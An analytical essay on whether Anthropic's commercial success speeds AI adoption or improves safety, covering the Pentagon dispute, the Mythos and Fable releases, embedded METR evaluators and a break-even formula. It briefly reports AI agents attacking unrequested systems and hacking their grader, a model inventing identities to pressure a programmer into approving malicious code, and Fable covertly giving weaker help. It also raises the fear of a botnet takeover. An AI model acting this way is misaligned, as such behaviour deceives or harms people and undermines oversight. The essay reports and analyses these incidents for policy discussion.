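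Anthropic's reputation did not speed adoption here, because few people outside the field had heard of the company. Instead, the decision to withhold Claude helped create its reputation. Perrigo writes that Altman and others had given similar warnings about AI, but that many people in the AI safety community found Amodei more credible because of that decision. In Spence's terms, withholding Claude was an informative signal because it was expensive.

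Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right, though the matter was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. AI companies might all be better off if everyone were careful, but the market rewards whichever takes the risk first. One company's restraint doesn't change that reward, and in this case the company's research was enough to alarm a rival without any release.

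The restraint also applied to only one model. Perrigo reports that by March 2024 Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable AI system available to the public.

### Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems

Anthropic gave the US military a frontier model on its classified systems earlier than it might otherwise have had one. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud division to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In late February 2026 it was still the only company that had supplied AI for use on classified systems, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). TechInformed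 reports that Amodei said Claude's classified uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations.

There is little sign that a reputation for safety won Anthropic this contract. Palantir and Amazon already had classified systems that Claude could run on. Perrigo writes that Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, had cultivated officials in Washington and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He also says that several Anthropic employees held security clearances. Officials may also have expected a careful company's model to be more reliable, but the other advantages could be enough to explain the contract.

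If rivals would have reached classified systems on the same date without Claude there, L would be about 15 months, from November 2024 to February 2026. The true figure is probably smaller. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025, so the Pentagon had other suppliers. It had less reason to hurry them onto classified systems while it could use Claude there.

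#### The dispute and the replacements

The dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance escalated in February 2026. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose but would accept no limits beyond those in US law. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday, 27 February, to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. That Friday, the government labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*.

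OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use within hours. xAI had reached its own four days earlier, so the Pentagon had a willing alternative before it carried out its threat. techyes reports that by early May the department had deals for classified use with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the start-up Reflection.

Signing a contract is quicker than replacing a model that people already use. President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using Anthropic's products but allowed six months to avoid disruption, which suggests that officials expected some work to take time to move. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* says that OpenAI declined to comment on whether it would take over Anthropic's work. Amodei offered to keep Claude available during a transition. But Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts"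 because it did not depend on any one supplier of language models, according to Fortune (2026).

A replacement was available on paper within hours, though it may have taken months to become available in practice. This makes it hard to argue that by early 2026 the military's use of AI depended on Anthropic's willingness to supply it. The argument is stronger for 2024 and 2025, when no other company had put a comparable model on classified systems.

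It is less clear whether Anthropic's refusal delayed the two uses it objected to. OpenAI agreed to "any lawful purpose", yet Altman said its agreement contained the same two limits, and the company later described a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. Kahn suggests that the contract may only restate current law and policy, which already restrict surveillance and require human judgement over lethal force. If so, the government could loosen the limits by changing its policy. But OpenAI kept control of its technical safeguards, ran its models in the cloud and assigned employees with security clearances to oversee their use. If these measures work, OpenAI may have preserved much of what Anthropic asked for.

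#### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the designation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the aid of Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help choose them. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

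A lead of a few months could determine whether the military had a technology in time for a particular war. If Anthropic had never worked with Palantir, the military might have entered this war without a frontier language model in Maven. xAI's agreement came only five days before the war began, which left very little time to connect a new model to a targeting system. But the Pentagon might have brought in one of its other suppliers in 2025.

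No one has publicly established how much Claude added. Maven is years older than Claude, and the number of targets measures what the whole system did. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike, though he said that a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty weakens the argument that a careful developer will make military AI safer, because a developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model on a classified system can do little to correct misuse.

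#### Where users went

Anthropic's refusal made it popular with the public. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude rose to first place on Apple's US chart of free apps. According to press reports, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent, although that could still be a small share of its users if few people normally delete it.

People who deleted ChatGPT and installed Claude already used AI, so their switch did not make AI use spread sooner. Others may have tried a chatbot for the first time because they admired Anthropic's stand, but an app chart doesn't distinguish them from people who switched. Ramp's payment data suggest that most of Anthropic's business customers that spring were also still paying OpenAI.

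The refusal was a costly signal, though its cost was hard to predict. The $200 million contract was worth only about 1 per cent of the $18 billion or more that Anthropic expected to earn in 2026. But Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which could have driven away many large customers and investors. The formal notice was much narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

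The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Unless a further appeal succeeds, Anthropic's insistence on safety terms will have shut it out of a market it was the first to enter.

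### Mythos, Fable and the months before rivals caught up

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company decided against a general release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland essay, Anthropic published 244 pages of documentation on the model and offered access to selected technology companies through Project Glasswing. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before less careful developers had similar models. By June about 200 organisations were taking part, according to robotwave's *AI Waves 13*.

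Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in how well Mythos could exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. By the seven-month estimate, models would otherwise have become as good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026.

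OpenAI got there sooner than the trend implied. Axios reported that in early September, about five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and at first limited the most powerful of those capabilities to trusted testers. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two versions of Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

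A lead of five to seven months is therefore a reasonable but uncertain estimate. The institute's two results come from very different networks, so they do not establish when OpenAI matched Mythos. Its December tests also had no active defenders, ran the models with their safeguards off, and mistakenly gave them extra access at the start. The announcement of Mythos may also have made OpenAI hurry. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow", and that the reverse is also true. If OpenAI did hurry because of Mythos, it would otherwise have taken longer to reach the same capability, and Anthropic brought that capability forward by more than five months.

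Most of the lead came from what Anthropic had built (L in the formula), not from buyers' trust. A company with no reputation for safety could have built the same model and had the same lead. Reputation may have helped Anthropic recruit organisations for Project Glasswing, since they had to let a powerful hacking tool examine their software. But they also had an obvious reason to want access before attackers had something similar.

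Caution delayed the wider release by two months. A less careful developer could have put Mythos on general sale in April, but Anthropic waited until 9 June to release Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet demand that spring, so it had a commercial reason to limit the number of users.

#### What the safeguards held back

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for requests in certain dangerous areas. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, requests about cyber-security or biology went to a weaker model. The public could therefore use Fable's general abilities, such as writing software, while the cyber capability that had worried Anthropic was supposed to stay with the approved organisations. Anthropic had given those organisations the capability months earlier than they would otherwise have had it, but as long as the safeguards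 held, it had given little of it early to the public, including criminals posing as ordinary users.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive warned the US government about a way to bypass the safeguards. The next day the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, three days after Fable's release. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

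If Anthropic was right, the bypass gave criminals nothing they could not already get elsewhere, so the advance was zero for those flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but it had some outside support. Stratechery (2026), Ben Thompson's newsletter on technology companies, called the administration "very likely wrong about Fable", though it held Anthropic responsible for the outcome. Even so, Anthropic's claim was about one bypass and does not cover others that people might find.

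Fable was available again by early September, when Anthropic released version 5.1. The interruption was a poor test of what customers do without a trusted supplier, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. Customers who lost Fable could switch to an older Claude without going to a rival or giving up AI.

Anthropic also loosened the safeguards in version 5.1. Axios reports that the company promised 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60 per cent fewer per session for some users on cyber-security. In the same week, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work. Five months after Mythos, a buyer could no longer assume that the developer best known for safety would impose the tighter restrictions.

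#### Copying and the length of the lead

A lead in AI also depends on how easily rivals can copy a model. In distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers and trains its own system on them. Thompson writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, "once released, are distilled and commoditized by open source models", mostly Chinese ones. A careful developer's release could therefore help less careful companies supply the same capability sooner, including to people the careful developer would turn away. Comparing release dates misses this effect because it treats the rival's later model as if it would have existed anyway.

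Robotwave argues that Fable's filter against distillation was meant to protect Anthropic's business, not the public. It may have done both, since making a model harder to copy prolongs the developer's lead and also keeps a dangerous capability from spreading to companies with weaker safeguards. Anthropic went further with requests for help in building advanced AI. According to robotwave, Fable gave less capable help with these without telling the user, rather than refusing them or passing them to a weaker model. Users were furious, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argues that a single misplaced element like this can badly damage an otherwise comprehensive safety policy.

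### Thompson's argument about a licence to compete

The episodes so far concern how buyers and rivals respond to Anthropic. Thompson is more interested in the company itself, and argues that its belief in its own safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

Thompson begins with an apparent contradiction. Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, released a version of it two months later, and then objected when the government intervened on safety grounds. Cynics conclude that the warnings were marketing. Thompson partly sympathises, but he was very impressed by Fable and accepts that the slow release may have been justified. He attributes Anthropic's behaviour to its economic position. Developers spend enormous sums on models that others soon copy, and if customers come to see all models as interchangeable, the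 profits will go elsewhere. Any company in that position would want to release its best model, obstruct imitators and keep close control of its customers. Thompson thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies doing these things.

The same justification can support much broader claims to power. Thompson, quoted in Reece (2026), reasons that if Anthropic's leaders think only they should develop the most advanced AI, they must also think only they should have the final say over it. Because the company predicts that AI will do all economic work, he concludes that its leadership "effectively wants to have power over everything and everyone".

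That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Amodei denies that he is casting Anthropic as "the good guys" and its competitors as bad, and he told Perrigo that he wanted to create conditions in which every developer could behave well. A developer can also want to be at the frontier without wanting to be the only one there. Thompson's narrower claim, that people who consider themselves careful will find it easier to justify competing hard, is better supported. Perrigo describes critics who make the related argument that Anthropic's frontier models add to dangerous competitive pressure, however good its safety research may be.

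This licence speeds the spread of AI only if it leads Anthropic to do something that neither Anthropic nor a rival would have done without it. Most of the behaviour Thompson describes does not meet that condition. OpenAI competes just as hard for customers without presenting itself as the only company that can be trusted with AI, and an ordinary company with Anthropic's models would probably have sold them at least as eagerly.

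The licence could have made more difference when Anthropic was founded. Its founders thought AI might be catastrophic and could have stayed out of the race to build it, but their confidence that they would be more careful than others allowed them to join. The industry gained another frontier developer. According to Reuters' account of 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT months sooner because Anthropic existed. Thompson's argument therefore matters more for the number of companies in the race than for how hard each competes.

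Anthropic replies that staying out would not have stopped the race. Besides arguing for studying the largest models, it said in 2023 that an organisation needs practice at building safety research into real products. The *Claude 4.5 Opus Soul Document*, an unofficial copy of a text that Anthropic used to train Claude, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". Its reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic was also betting that "a safer technology makes more money".

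The reply that AI is coming "regardless" is probably correct over a decade. OpenAI was developing chatbots before it heard about Claude, the Pentagon had seven other suppliers within ten weeks of dropping Anthropic, and OpenAI matched or passed Mythos within months. But Anthropic could still make AI come sooner. The reply is convincing if a few months matter little, but much less so for a use such as military targeting, where they could matter a great deal.

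Thompson's critics can also point out that Anthropic's principles cost it money when it held back Claude in 2022, giving up the lead in chatbots, and when it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its contract in 2026. A company that used safety only as an excuse to pursue its own interests would have had good reason to do the opposite. Both decisions improved Anthropic's reputation, which has commercial value, but the company could not have known in advance that the benefits would exceed the costs.

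The licence also has limits. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in Perrigo's profile that voluntary safety commitments could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". In September, Anthropic dropped its requirement to store enterprise customers' data, a change Thompson himself attributed to the company's need for revenue and strong competition from OpenAI.

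## What is gained when the safest developer wins customers

Speeding the spread of AI by a few months may be acceptable if the company that does it also makes AI safer. Anthropic's defenders can point to four gains from its commercial success. Some customers use its models instead of riskier ones. Rivals raise their safety standards to compete. Sales pay for safety research on the most advanced models, and governments listen to a company that builds them. Only the first gain depends directly on the diversion share, d. The others could be large even if few of Anthropic's customers came from a rival.

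### How much safer the safest developer is

When a customer switches to a safer developer, the risk per use falls by the difference in risk between the two systems, which is hard to measure. The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or slightly lower. No company scored higher than a D on its plans for controlling AI as capable as people.

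If the grades are a fair guide, a customer gains much more by switching to Anthropic from xAI than from OpenAI, which most of Anthropic's business customers have also paid. But the experts graded policies, research and openness, not the harm from a typical customer's use, and the leading companies have released new models since then.

The incidents of 2026 also suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in safety may be modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on one of Anthropic's, in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during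 a British government test to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code.

Amodei runs a competitor, so his ranking of the incidents is not neutral. Counting incidents would not settle the matter either, because a company that looks harder for misbehaviour and discloses more of it will seem worse.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's larger claim is that it also makes other companies' models safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the race to the top means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using competition to make rivals adopt it, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the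 practice.

He says customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect, so by his account the main pressure comes from hiring, and a company can attract researchers without selling agents to every bank. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but worries that candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

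Safety frameworks provide a test, because Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it set out levels of capability that would require stronger safeguards and promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

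That order of events is consistent with a race to the top, but Anthropic was not the only one pushing for such frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and was then called ARC Evals, had promoted the idea to all developers. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google might well have written frameworks without Anthropic's example, perhaps somewhat later.

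Competition has since weakened some of the promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Its revised policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on.

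Kaplan's reasoning is sound if a pause by one company just lets a less careful one take the lead, but it fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top. A pause was the most demanding thing Anthropic had promised, so rivals had the least reason to copy it, and in the end Anthropic moved towards their position. The race to the top seems to work better for practices that demand little of a company, such as publishing a document.

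Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review, which has let outsiders find faults in them. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. In May METR (2026) was much more critical of another report's section on AI that automates AI research. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions.

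### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for similar reasons. METR had already started work at Anthropic on 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent 11 weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment.

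The evaluators found that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. Its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

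In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. Without outsiders who had read both versions of the report, the public would not have known how close the judgment was.

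But Anthropic decided how much the evaluators could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team was offered a job by Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

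It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators will spread as safety frameworks did. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They examined a version from July or earlier, so OpenAI may have been opening up to outsiders before Amodei made his commitment.

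### Money and access for safety research

Anthropic's sales have made it rich enough to pay for almost any safety research it wants. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion of it, and it had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. It had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power.

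Nobody outside the company knows how much of that computing power will go to safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing risks. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the visit, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but the check would have directly tested whether a new customer's money pays for more safety research or mostly for more powerful models.

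A new customer certainly pays for some safety research and some of the work that makes models harder to control. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that more revenue buys more computing power, which helps keep growth going. He estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If a developer's budget grows tenfold and safety research keeps its share, spending on safety research grows tenfold, but so does spending on the other work.

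Access to advanced models is a better argument than money for wanting the safest developer to win customers. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Other companies can use whatever Anthropic publishes, so these insights could also benefit people who never buy Claude.

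But a company can study a model without selling it, as Anthropic did with the first Claude, and METR can study models that others built. Sales are necessary only to pay for training. Safety research is also coming to depend on the systems it is meant to make safe. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models do more and more of its research, including its safety research, and that the company warns investors that a misaligned model "could undermine that work".

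### Influence on policy

Anthropic has had some influence on AI law in California, though not always toward stricter rules. In 2024 it asked legislators to soften a safety bill, SB 1047, and they accepted several of its changes. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 it endorsed a narrower bill, SB 53, shortly before the legislature passed it. Since January 2026 that law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a practice Anthropic had adopted voluntarily is now compulsory. But the bill's main author had been working on AI safety for years and might have succeeded without the company's support.

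Amodei also campaigned in 2025 against a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, so it is hard to credit any single opponent with its defeat.

#### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Two things changed his mind. He writes that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The swarm of OpenAI agents also alarmed him. He fears that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

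He proposes that each developer admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment. In Part 2, published in November, he outlined legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

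These proposals would slow development but not adoption, so a bank could keep giving more work to existing models. But the bank and its regulators would have longer to get used to one generation of agents before the next arrived.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Limiting the pace of development while Anthropic was ahead might protect its lead. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan, which would be surprising if they thought it served only Anthropic.

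Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that precautions could slow it down relative to its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company's central business plan is to have its models help build better ones, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. A company can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. But the essay affects Anthropic's reputation immediately, and it will have little effect on the pace of AI until governments or rivals agree to a limit.

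### Whether Anthropic's success makes the race faster

Critics reply that the same pressure that makes rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices also makes them hurry. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing others into both. He doesn't think the second makes up for the first, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

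METR's assessment is the best evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, on which the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

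METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why this would mean that AI has made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from computing power and from better methods. If the two had contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. (One unit from each source makes two, and one plus three makes four.)

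Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the improvement in methods at two- to threefold, which would require four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

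None of this establishes that customers made Anthropic faster. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the most obvious thing for Anthropic to buy with customers' money. But that money also pays for experiments and for the copies of Claude that help with research. Some of the evidence also comes from models that no customer can use. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

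Anthropic's defenders answer that the race would go on without it. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says that AI companies across the industry have begun using AI to help build its successors. If rivals would have reached this point at about the same time without Anthropic, then it has added little to the pace.

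This reply is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If OpenAI watches Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety practices, it probably also watches closely enough to speed up when Anthropic releases a better model, as it seems to have done with ChatGPT. If OpenAI would do the same thing whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic has neither accelerated the race nor made it safer. A defender needs a reason to think that rivals respond more to Anthropic's standards than to its speed. Amodei's hiring tactic is one, since it puts pressure on rivals without requiring a more powerful model. He also says that the race to the top still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep part of its influence.

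### Where the two effects cancel

A simple formula gives the number of customers who must come from rivals for the gain from safer use to outweigh the harm from new use. Let r be the yearly per-use risk of a rival's system and s that of the safest developer's. Let c be the harm from scale that each user adds, for example by putting people out of work or making institutions more dependent on AI, and let b be the yearly benefit of using AI. All four are in the same units, and b and c are the same whichever system a customer uses.

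A customer who switches from the rival reduces harm by r − s. The values of b and c make no difference, because this customer would have used AI anyway. A customer who is new to AI adds s + c − b. New use therefore does net harm only if s + c exceeds b. If it doesn't, winning new users is a good thing and there is nothing to trade off. Otherwise the two effects cancel when

d(r − s) = (1 − d)(s + c − b)

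which gives a break-even diversion share of

d = (s + c − b)/(r + c − b)

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| r | s | c | b | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 73% |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 93% |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 43% |

With the values in the top row, each switch reduces harm by 4 and each new user adds 11, so the developer needs almost three switches to offset one new user. If it is only slightly safer than its rival (s = 9), it needs 14 switches. With the top-row values and a benefit of 8, the net harm from a new user falls to 3, and fewer than half of the added customers have to come from rivals. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is therefore about b and c, which don't depend on how careful Anthropic is.

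Ramp's payment data imply that at least 72 per cent of Anthropic's net gain in business customers in the winter of 2025–26 came from firms that already paid for AI, assuming no firms stopped paying for it. That figure is close to the 73 per cent in the table only by coincidence, and it counts firms rather than tasks.

Suppose that 80 of 100 added customers already use a rival. If all 80 move their existing work to the safer system, risk falls by 320. The 20 new users add 220, so the net reduction is 100. Now suppose that 40 of the 80 keep the rival for their old work and use the safer system only for tasks they had never given to AI. Only the other 40 replace their use of the rival, which reduces risk by 160, while the remaining 60 customers add 660. The same 100 customers now increase risk by a net 500.

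Many new users would have adopted AI later anyway, and whether winning them early does more good than harm depends on how much later. With the values in the top row, and counting over ten years, winning a customer who would have bought from the rival after t years adds 11 to total harm in each of the first t years and subtracts 4 in each remaining year. This does more good than harm if t is less than about two years and eight months. If s is 9, the limit is only eight months. Both results assume that the developer stays safer than its rival for the whole decade and that a year of early use is no worse than a year of late use. If c is 10 instead of 5 during the early years, because nobody has had time to prepare, the limit for s = 6 falls to two years.

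The safer developer also affects people who never become its customers. Suppose that for every 100 customers it adds, ten other firms that would otherwise have used no AI copy them but buy from the rival. The break-even share in the top row then rises by ten points, to 83 per cent. If nobody copies the new customers, but the rival keeps five customers for each one the safer developer adds and competition leads it to cut its risk from 10 to 9.7, the break-even share instead falls by ten points, to 63 per cent. If competition makes the rival 3 per cent riskier, the share rises to 83 per cent. A slight change in a large rival's behaviour can therefore matter as much as a substantial change in where Anthropic's customers come from, which is why the dispute over the two races is important.

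### Keeping the gain without the speed

A developer could release its riskiest systems in stages, first to customers who already use a rival's equivalent, then to newcomers as evidence of safety arrives. Suppose that 60 of 100 added customers would come from a rival and 40 would be new to this kind of AI. Using the values in the top row, serving all 100 does a net harm of 200. If half of the newcomers have to wait, the result is a net gain of 20.

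But some of those who have to wait will go to a rival. The harm is 15 for a newcomer who goes to the rival, compared with 11 for one who goes to the safer developer. Refusing a newcomer therefore helps only if the chance of losing them to the rival is below 73 per cent, the same figure as the break-even share. Staged access also tends to favour large, well-connected organisations, as it did when Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies first. Small hospitals and firms may be the last to get tools that would help them, and the developer gives up revenue while they wait.

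A developer could state what it has tested instead of just calling an agent safe. For example, it could say that it tested whether criminals could hijack the agent, but not whether the agent ranks money-laundering cases correctly or what happens to investigators' skills after two years. The bank would then have no reason to treat the developer's care about one danger as evidence about another. Such statements require testing, which costs money, and they put an honest developer at a disadvantage against a rival that makes vague promises. Buyers might also stop reading them if lawyers wrote them mainly to avoid liability. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring every developer to use the same short form.

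For work that is hard to check, the developer's contract could require customers to test the agent against their own staff on a random sample of cases, and to keep enough trained people to take over if the agent failed. This would make adoption slower, easier to reverse and more informative. But the extra staff would cost money, and some customers would buy from a supplier that had fewer requirements.

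Developers could also publish figures on what their customers used before and which tasks those customers had never given to AI. Asking customers a few questions when they sign up, and again a year later, would give a much better estimate of d than payment records can. Customers might object to revealing their plans, and some would not know what they would otherwise have done, but this is probably the cheapest of the measures.

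An industry-wide speed limit, as Amodei proposes, would remove a cautious company's fear of losing customers to a faster one. It would be the hardest measure to introduce. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and inspectors would have to verify the limit inside companies that treat their research methods as secret. China would have to accept a similar limit, or the United States would have to be confident of staying ahead if China did not. And if the limit worked, patients would wait longer for treatments that faster AI might have helped to find.
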